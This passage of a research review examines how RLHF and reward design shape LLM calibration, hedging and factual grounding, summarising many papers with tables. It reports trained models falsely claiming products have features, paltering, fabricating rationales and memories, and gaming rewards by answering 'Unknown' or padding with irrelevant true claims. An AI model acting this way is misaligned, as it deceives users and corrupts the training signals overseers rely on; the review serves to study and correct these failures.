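- It is indifferent to truth if it writes whichever figure suits the argument, whatever the records show.
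- It is sincerely overconfident if it misreads the records as showing no strikes, and then writes that a strike is out of the question.

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measurement. They asked a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. They then recorded whether the model claimed in conversation that the statement was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The Bullshit Index is

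$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Take four statements to which a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it denies the first two and affirms the others, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. If it affirms the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

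The index does not depend on whether the model's claims are true. A model that believes falsehoods and repeats them gets a low score, so the index cannot detect overconfidence. Calibration has the opposite limitation, since it does not measure whether the model's claims match its beliefs.

Wen and colleagues did not measure the model's beliefs, so their experiment can't show whether it lied. The model had usually seen too little of the passage to know the answer, so indifference describes its behaviour better than lying.

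### Selling the cheapest product

Liang and colleagues measured this indifference in a simulated shop. A user asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of features. The researchers varied what the table contained for the cheapest product, then compared models from before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, these are the shares of responses claiming that the product had the feature:

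| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Here the model had the facts, so the main objection to the reading experiment does not apply. But the user could not see those facts, and the reward depended on the user's immediate satisfaction, so training again favoured claims that pleased a user who couldn't check them.

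The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims did. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about what was true.

They also had a model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for four forms of bullshit. For each one, they used a regression to estimate how much it reduced the value of the user's eventual purchase. A negative number means a worse purchase:

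| Form | Rise in frequency after RLHF | Effect on purchase before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent text with no substance | 39.8 points | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words: vague qualifiers that avoid commitment | 26.8 points | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering: true statements chosen to mislead | 57.8 points | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims: assertions without support | 55.6 points | −0.58 | −0.53 |

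Empty rhetoric, the closest of these to the assured Ellery justification, had no detectable effect on what people bought. Paltering did the most damage after RLHF. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. Each sentence in such a justification can be true and checkable. The sparse Ellery justification would be paltering if both strikes had followed the two most recent ballots and the writer had left that out.

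The shopping models made firm false claims more often, but they also used more weasel words, which doesn't fit the idea that RLHF simply makes models sound surer. Both can please a user without committing the assistant to anything the user could check.

The effects were much smaller outside the shopping tests. All four forms rose by 8 to 10 points on BullshitEval, the researchers' set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice or recommendations, and by 4 to 10 points on political questions. The shopping results probably reflect training concentrated on one narrow kind of sale.

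The labels are unreliable. People who labelled the same texts agreed only slightly better than chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The model judge matched their majority label 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority means little when individuals disagree so much. The figures for false claims about features are more reliable because the researchers controlled what the table showed.

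Liang and colleagues also found that, without any further training, telling GPT-4o-mini to think before it answered raised empty rhetoric by 20.9 points and paltering by 11.5. Reasoning more led the model to write more, and some of the added text sounded analytical but had no content.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers call everything they do to a model after it has learned to predict text "post-training". It includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice exam questions. They took the probability a model gave to each answer letter as its confidence. The table gives calibration error in percentage points, with the post-trained models in their usual chat format:

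| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

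Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Post-training itself caused most of the loss in calibration, and the chat format added a little. The format has this effect because of what the researchers call ownership bias. Depending on how the researchers asked, models gave an answer 16 to 27 points more confidence when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's.

Users don't see these probabilities. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, separately for each of the four options, the average error was about 39 points before post-training and about 61 after. So even before post-training, when the models' probabilities were well calibrated, the confidence they stated was not.

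Training on any reward can raise accuracy and calibration error together, as in the table, even if raters don't prefer confident wording. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and A is right in 70% of such cases. Raters slightly prefer A, choosing it in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(5), or about 148, so the model now answers A 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 58% to about 70% because it rarely gives the less likely answer. But if the 99.7% is read as the model's confidence, the model is overconfident by about 30 points.

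In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests, models trained only to predict text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

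One proposed explanation is that training a model to predict text tends to correct miscalibration, while training it to maximise a reward has no such correction built in. If a text predictor is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could predict better by lowering that confidence, so further training tends to remove the error.

The paper's most useful comparison is between three versions of one Mistral model. The original and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation, was much worse calibrated. This suggests that preference optimisation caused the poor calibration, at least in that model.

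Rewarding correct answers can also worsen calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program rather than a rater checks the answers. It reports that models became more confident during training and their overconfidence got worse. By contrast, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that reinforcement learning slightly reduced a Qwen model's calibration error, to 13.5 points, because its accuracy rose towards its high confidence. The model became hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its developers had also already trained it with reinforcement learning before the experiment.

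Benchmarks can also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than an honest "I don't know".

Worse calibration after training is well established in open models, but it is weak evidence for the worry about confident justifications. It shows that rewards concentrate a model's answers, whereas the studies of hedging and stated confidence in reward models give more direct evidence about wording.

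### Stated confidence in models from 2026

Companies rarely release versions of their leading models from before post-training, so outsiders can test only the finished models. Those tests measure how well calibrated a model is, but they don't identify the cause.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading model on 87 open problems in research mathematics. The model estimated its chance of resolving each problem, then attempted it. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 10% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better. Estimating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and estimating 10% would have scored about 0.09. Although its estimates were far too high overall, the model tended to give higher ones to the problems it went on to solve, with a discrimination of 0.71.

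On more ordinary tasks, calibration varies, even for a single model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Across models from six developers, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more.

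*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points, when asked whether portraits were AI-generated. The best models tested in July were nearly calibrated. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. The best calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, was underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models did not always do better than older ones.

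Post-training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident. But a model whose stated confidence is well calibrated on one task may not be well calibrated on another.

### The argument of "The Polite Liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) states the worry most strongly, arguing on philosophical grounds that RLHF makes models bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense. Raters reward fluent, complete answers and mark down "I don't know", so models learn to sound knowledgeable whether or not they have evidence. In one example, a chatbot with no access to a clock says that it is 3:47 in the afternoon in Tokyo, then apologises when challenged. DeVilling attributes this behaviour to "structural indifference", meaning that the reward has no term for truth.

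The evidence he cites only weakly supports his conclusion. He relies on a medical study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' for quality and empathy. As he notes, the study did not separately assess accuracy, so the chatbot's answers may have been better. He also cites false answers to trick questions and invented legal cases. These show that trained models fabricate, but they include no comparison with the same models before RLHF. For the claim that raters prefer assertive text to hedged text, he cites a 2020 paper on training models to write summaries, a task in which the writer's own doubt seldom comes up. Experiments on advice support the narrower claim that people penalise advisers for expressing self-doubt but accept stated odds.

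The experiments with Llama models support his claim better than his own sources do. The shopping assistant kept much of its knowledge of the product but stopped reporting it, which is close to the indifference he describes. The repaired reading experiment counts against his claim, because a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences raised accuracy once it could read the story. That reward had no separate term for truth, but truth still affected the score. The indifference therefore seems to depend on what the grader can see, not on RLHF itself.

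DeVilling also claims that trained models are "internally well-calibrated but externally overconfident". The first half conflicts with measurements by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and by Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that post-training often makes the internal probabilities less calibrated too. Discrimination, the ability to separate doubtful answers from likely correct ones, survives better. Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities can identify doubtful answers even when its explanations barely do. The probabilities can still do this if they are all too high.

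Calibration in a model's hidden probabilities doesn't help a reader who sees only the written justification. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, the reader has no warning about the 15 errors.

DeVilling describes developers' usual aim as making models "helpful, harmless, honest", and notes that Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles, includes truthfulness among them. He argues that in practice honesty has meant only that a model doesn't overtly lie, and proposes a stricter norm that a model should state each claim only as firmly as its evidence allows. Even that norm would not rule out paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. An assistant could praise a fund's past returns, with good evidence for every claim,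 and leave out the risks the reader needs to know about.

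## Rewarding calibrated confidence

DeVilling's norm is hard to teach through raters who can't see the evidence. When someone can eventually mark an answer right or wrong, developers can instead ask the model for a probability and make the reward depend on both that probability and whether the answer was right.

### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other number does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the true chance is p and the forecaster says q. The event happens with probability p and costs (1 − q)², and otherwise the cost is q². The average cost is

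$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is due to luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for misstating the odds, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21. Stating 0.95 adds 0.25², or 0.0625, for a total of 0.2725.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for a false claim of certainty.

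The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so higher is better. In the same example, an honest forecast averages −0.61 and a forecast of 0.95 averages −0.93. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty.

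A reward for correctness alone gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right receives 0.7 on average whether the model adds "I'm 70% sure" or "undoubtedly". Overstating confidence therefore doesn't lower the model's reward, and raises it if the reward also favours assured wording.

### Adding a Brier term to correctness

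Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a price on bluffing by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With a = 1 for a right answer, a = 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.49 if the model states 0.7, and 0.4275 if it claims 0.95.

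The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty, and stated its confidence as a number. The table shows calibration error in percentage points, and the last two columns average the results on six question sets that the model had not trained on.

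| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 |

When the model was trained on correctness alone, its confidence was no guide to which answers were right. Adding the Brier term fixed much of this and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still 21 points. Damani and colleagues also note that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

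They also tested whether the improved calibration came from the written analysis or the reward. When they told the model trained with the Brier term to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 3 points to 9. When they told the correctness-only model to write such an analysis, its error fell only from 37 to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### When a wrong answer pays

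Rewarding a model for both correct answers and calibrated confidence creates a new risk, because the model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards make this worthwhile.

A reward for calibrated confidence can give one score for a right answer and another for a wrong one, with both depending on the stated confidence. To be safe from gaming, it must be a proper scoring rule. The score must also rise with confidence when the answer is right and fall with confidence when it is wrong, and a model that states its confidence accurately must score higher on average as its chance of being right goes up. Many plausible rewards fail this last condition.

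Doubling the weight of the Brier term in the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* can make giving up score higher than an honest attempt. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0 under either weight. With the doubled weight, a model that has probability p of being right and honestly reports it averages p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt averages −0.12 with the doubled weight and 0.09 with the original. Adding an ordinary logarithmic score to correctness is worse than doubling the Brier term, because giving up then scores higher whenever p is below about 0.65.

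Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
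| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Some of the trained models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and would have looked excellent if judged only on calibration.

The incentive doesn't always affect training. The double Brier term barely lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but wiped it out on another, and the researchers can't yet predict which will happen. Even a reward that met all their conditions for a safe formula, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, left accuracy 13 to 20 points lower on the second set.

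### Training only the confidence

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid this kind of gaming by keeping the answer out of reach of the reward. The model first answers the question. The researchers then treat that answer as fixed text, have the model state a confidence from 0 to 10, and update it only on the number. With the confidence rescaled to a probability q, the reward is logarithmic:

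$$R = \begin{cases} \ln q & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \ln(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

They keep q slightly away from 0 and 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Tan and colleagues found that the same kind of reward destroyed accuracy when the model could also change its answers. Here, accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia question set, stayed at 63.1%. The calibration error of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters fell from 34.6 points to 2.3. Its discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.86, so the model was not just stating lower confidence on every answer.

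Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested the two methods from Leng and colleagues, which tie confidence to raters' choices or to the reward model's scores. Their calibration errors were 32.6 and 36.1 points, about the same as without either method. All three methods train stated confidence, but only *Rewarding Doubt* checks whether the answers are correct, which probably accounts for much of the difference in calibration.

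The skill carried over unevenly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 44.8 points to 11.5. On CommonsenseQA it stayed at about 29, although the model's confidence became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The training doesn't change the answer, including its wording. An answer could still open with "undoubtedly" and end with a confidence of 4 out of 10, and the reader would have to decide which to believe.

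### Scoring the confidence a reader takes away

Two methods from 2024 put the reader inside the reward. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, reward a whole paragraph for the forecasts it leads someone to make:

1. The model writes a paragraph in response to an open request, such as a summary of a patient's case.
2. A reader who relies on that paragraph gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, such as the diagnosis.
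3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

Suppose the patient has condition A. If a paragraph puts A at 60% and mentions B as an alternative, the reader gives A a probability of about 0.6, for a reward of −0.51. If it flatly asserts B, the reader gives A a probability near zero, and the reward is far more negative.

To teach the model to write such paragraphs, Band and colleagues first sampled many answers to each request and had a larger model merge them into one, giving each claim a confidence that matched how often it appeared. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the results, then applied the reward using a model trained to stand in for the reader. In tests with people, readers' forecasts were much better calibrated than with a version trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. The benefit extended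 to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. The researchers attribute some of the accuracy there to claims that were less precise but still correct, so vagueness can be one way to satisfy this reward.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, reduce the reader's forecast to a decision to accept or reject an answer. One model writes ten responses to each trivia question. A second model, the listener, sees each response with the answer itself blanked out and estimates from the wording whether to accept it. Pairs of responses then become preference data for direct preference optimisation, under this ranking:

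- Best, and equally good: a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects.
- Worse: a right answer that the listener rejects.
- Worst: a wrong answer that the listener accepts.

Five people judged a Mistral model's answers to questions whose answers they didn't already know. They accepted 32 wrong answers before the model was trained and 17 afterwards, a drop of 47%, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The sample is small, but these people noticed the change in the model's wording.

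The trained model hedged more and often said it didn't know. When it was right, it tended to add details or sound more authoritative. When asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." This rationale is extremely confident and offers no supporting facts, but it is a complete success under this reward because the answer is right and the listener would accept it.

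### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Predictions about the future can be scored against what actually happens. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, and another 100,000 generated by software. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned, and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and each only once, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes.

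The test used 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 |

The trained model beat a much larger one, and both were well behind the market.

A common training method undermines the Brier score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several forecasts for the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each forecast's advantage (its score minus the group's average) by the spread of scores in the group. Trained this way without other safeguards, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, it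 reasoned that this was extremely unlikely and answered 0.000. When the model was trained without the division, 7.9% of its forecasts were that extreme.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explain what the division does. In a large group, it pulls the model's forecasts away from the true chances q towards

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

where σ_k is the spread of scores within the group when outcome k happens. (The full formula adds a small constant to each spread.) Suppose the true chance of a strike at Ellery is 10% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around that figure. If there is a strike, small differences between the forecasts change the score nine times as much as they do if there isn't. Dividing by the spread removes that difference, so the rare, expensive surprise counts for a ninth of what it should. The new target is 0.1/9 against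 0.9, or about 1.2%. An honest 10% becomes near certainty that there will be no strike, with no rater's taste involved. In general the division can also flatten forecasts, but in the AlphaBet experiments it made them too extreme, and the share of correct top choices hardly changed.

AlphaBet itself trains a model to search for its own evidence. The model returns to each event on several dates, sees only news published by then, and gets a Brier reward each time. Training used 1,028 Polymarket events. On later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score of the open model GLM-4.5-Air fell from 0.731 to 0.626, roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. (This version of the score adds up the errors for every option, so it runs higher than for yes-or-no questions. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771.)

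Ye and colleagues then measured separately how training affected finding evidence and using it. They gave several models the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before training and those it found afterwards. The later articles improved each model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. With no articles, it was still ahead by 0.035, more than half of that advantage, which suggests that much of what it learned was better default odds.

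*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's calibration can improve while it does less research. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to search the web under a Brier reward. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40% and it finished ahead of four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. The researchers call this evidence discipline, and they may well be right. But the model's Brier score was 0.254, and on the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, where lower is better, always answering 50% scores 0.25.

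The other result concerns OpenForecaster, the training method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). Its prompt includes the scoring rule, which is the formula from *Beyond Binary Rewards* shifted down by 1. The method trains on articles that the researchers collected in advance. When Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air and let the model search, the trained model used its tools less than the untrained version. It also scored worse on the first of their two benchmarks (0.765 against 0.731), but better on the second.

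Researchers can now also run this kind of training on live questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model to forecast events that have not happened yet, using a Brier reward calculated once the outcomes are known. The model's forecasts improved over consecutive days of training.

### Invented reasons behind sound numbers

None of these rewards checks the justification. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, are explicit about this for their own experiment, in which the reward depends only on the final probability and the outcome. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions, separately with five proper scoring rules, and tested each version on 965 more:

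| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 11.0 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 | 363 |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 | 790 |
| Beta, weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 | 2,692 |

Forecasts improved in all five trained versions, but the length of the accompanying text varied widely, and the version that wrote the most was the least accurate of the five. Each version was trained only once for this comparison, so chance may explain some of the differences in length. But versions with nearly equal Brier scores differed in length by a factor of two or three, as one would expect when the reward does not depend on the text.

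Without the division by spread, the 2025 forecaster gave less extreme probabilities, but some of its reasoning switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or broke down into fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations, plus a bonus for the quality of the explanation. These additions helped, but the bonus brings back a grader that scores the text without checking it against anything.

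Invented evidence is harder to catch than gibberish. In the Ellery example, suppose the model writes eight rationales. One cites the real ballot count, 2 strikes in 20, and gives 10%. Another cites an invented signed pay deal and gives 2%. No strike happens, so the second scores better, and training makes inventions like it slightly more likely. Over thousands of questions, invented evidence that leads to bad odds will lose reward, which does discourage it. But if the model gets 10% from its default odds and then cites 35 invented ballots as the reason, the false count doesn't affect the forecast, so no number of outcomes will expose it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can induce reasoning that merely rationalises it.

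Rewards that depend on a listener's judgment have a similar gap. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often supported their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the theatre. Their ranking discourages such a story when the answer is wrong and the listener believes it. But when the answer is right, the story helps persuade the listener, and the response ranks among the best.

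Stating a confidence for each claim narrows the gap between confidence and factual grounding but doesn't close it. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, who is South African, the model trained by Band and colleagues said it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. It also gave 90% confidence to the claim that he had won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, which is a prize for business journalism. A model can be calibrated on average and still give 90% confidence to a claim it invented, so readers have to check each claim to find the invented ones.

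## Rewarding claims that evidence supports

A reward based only on the forecast doesn't penalize invented ballots in the rationale if the probability is sound. To discourage such inventions, developers have to check the rationale against evidence. Several groups have trained models this way since 2025, and nearly every reward formula they tried had a loophole.

### From claims to a score

Computing a grounding reward usually takes four steps. A language model splits the response into single claims, a search finds passages about each claim, a model marks each claim as supported or not, and a formula turns the marks into a number. VeriScore, a widely used checker, extracts only claims that evidence could verify, so it should skip a statement like "I put the chance at 10%".

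The sparse justification for the Ellery forecast makes three checkable claims: the 20 ballots, the 2 strikes, and the notice listing talks until 15 July. When the records and the notice are available, all three count as supported. In the version with 35 ballots and an invented notice, only the claim about the 2 strikes is supported. The assured justification has no checkable claims to extract, because no record lists a union's leverage.

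Here F is the number of supported claims and T the total:

| Text | F and T | Share, F/T | Count, F | Smoothed share, F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse justification | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.75 |
| "Ellery has a port" | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sparse version plus 30 true facts about the harbour | 33 of 33 | 1.00 | 33 | 0.97 |
| Version with false ballots and notice | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
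| Assured justification | 0 of 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas score the true version higher than the false one, which a grader without the records could not do. But under the simple share, a model that has low confidence in its facts does best by writing something trivial. The count rewards padding, and so does the smoothed share, but less strongly.

The marks are also sometimes wrong, especially when VeriScore rejects a claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already marked. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it rejects many claims that people consider supported by the evidence. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. This is a problem for a fact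 like the Ellery ballot count, which might exist only in a union's files. If the search finds neither the records nor the notice, the true and false versions both score 0.

### Adding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into the padding problem in early experiments at Meta. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then supplied a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their reward adds two terms to the smoothed share:

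$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu W$$

The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one the model gave before training, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

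| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

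The second trained version has the highest supported share in the table and the lowest win rate. It got its score by making general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The researchers chose the version rewarded for supported share and relevance as their main model, so the detail term in the formula has a weight of zero for that model. Nearly half of its 23-point gain in accuracy came before reinforcement learning, from fine-tuning on the most accurate of the original model's answers.

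Whether a relevance bonus of 0.1 is enough to deter padding depends on the answer's length. Suppose the judge gives the bonus to the sparse Ellery justification, for a total of 0.85, and withholds it from a padded version. With three true but irrelevant sentences added, the padded version still scores higher, at 6/7, or about 0.86. An answer with 29 supported claims and 11 unsupported ones, which is typical of Meta's main model, would need about 22 such sentences to gain from padding. The formula therefore discourages padding much more in long answers than in short ones.

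Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others. None reproduced in full, and when the researchers applied all five to the same Llama model, none substantially improved factuality. In their rerun of Meta's method, 36% of biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. They ran about a tenth of Meta's training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so the rerun doesn't refute Meta's result, but it does show that the result isn't easy to get with little compute.

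They also found that the choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Meta's evaluation used only automatic graders, so people have yet to confirm that its answers improved.

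### One mark for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) removed partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward is 1 if a model finds no contradiction between the whole response and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. They compared this reward with others on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to everyday requests.

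| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Model judge's rating of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The second row is directly relevant to the worry about convincing justifications. Training on a general quality rating barely changed the win rate and made the long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

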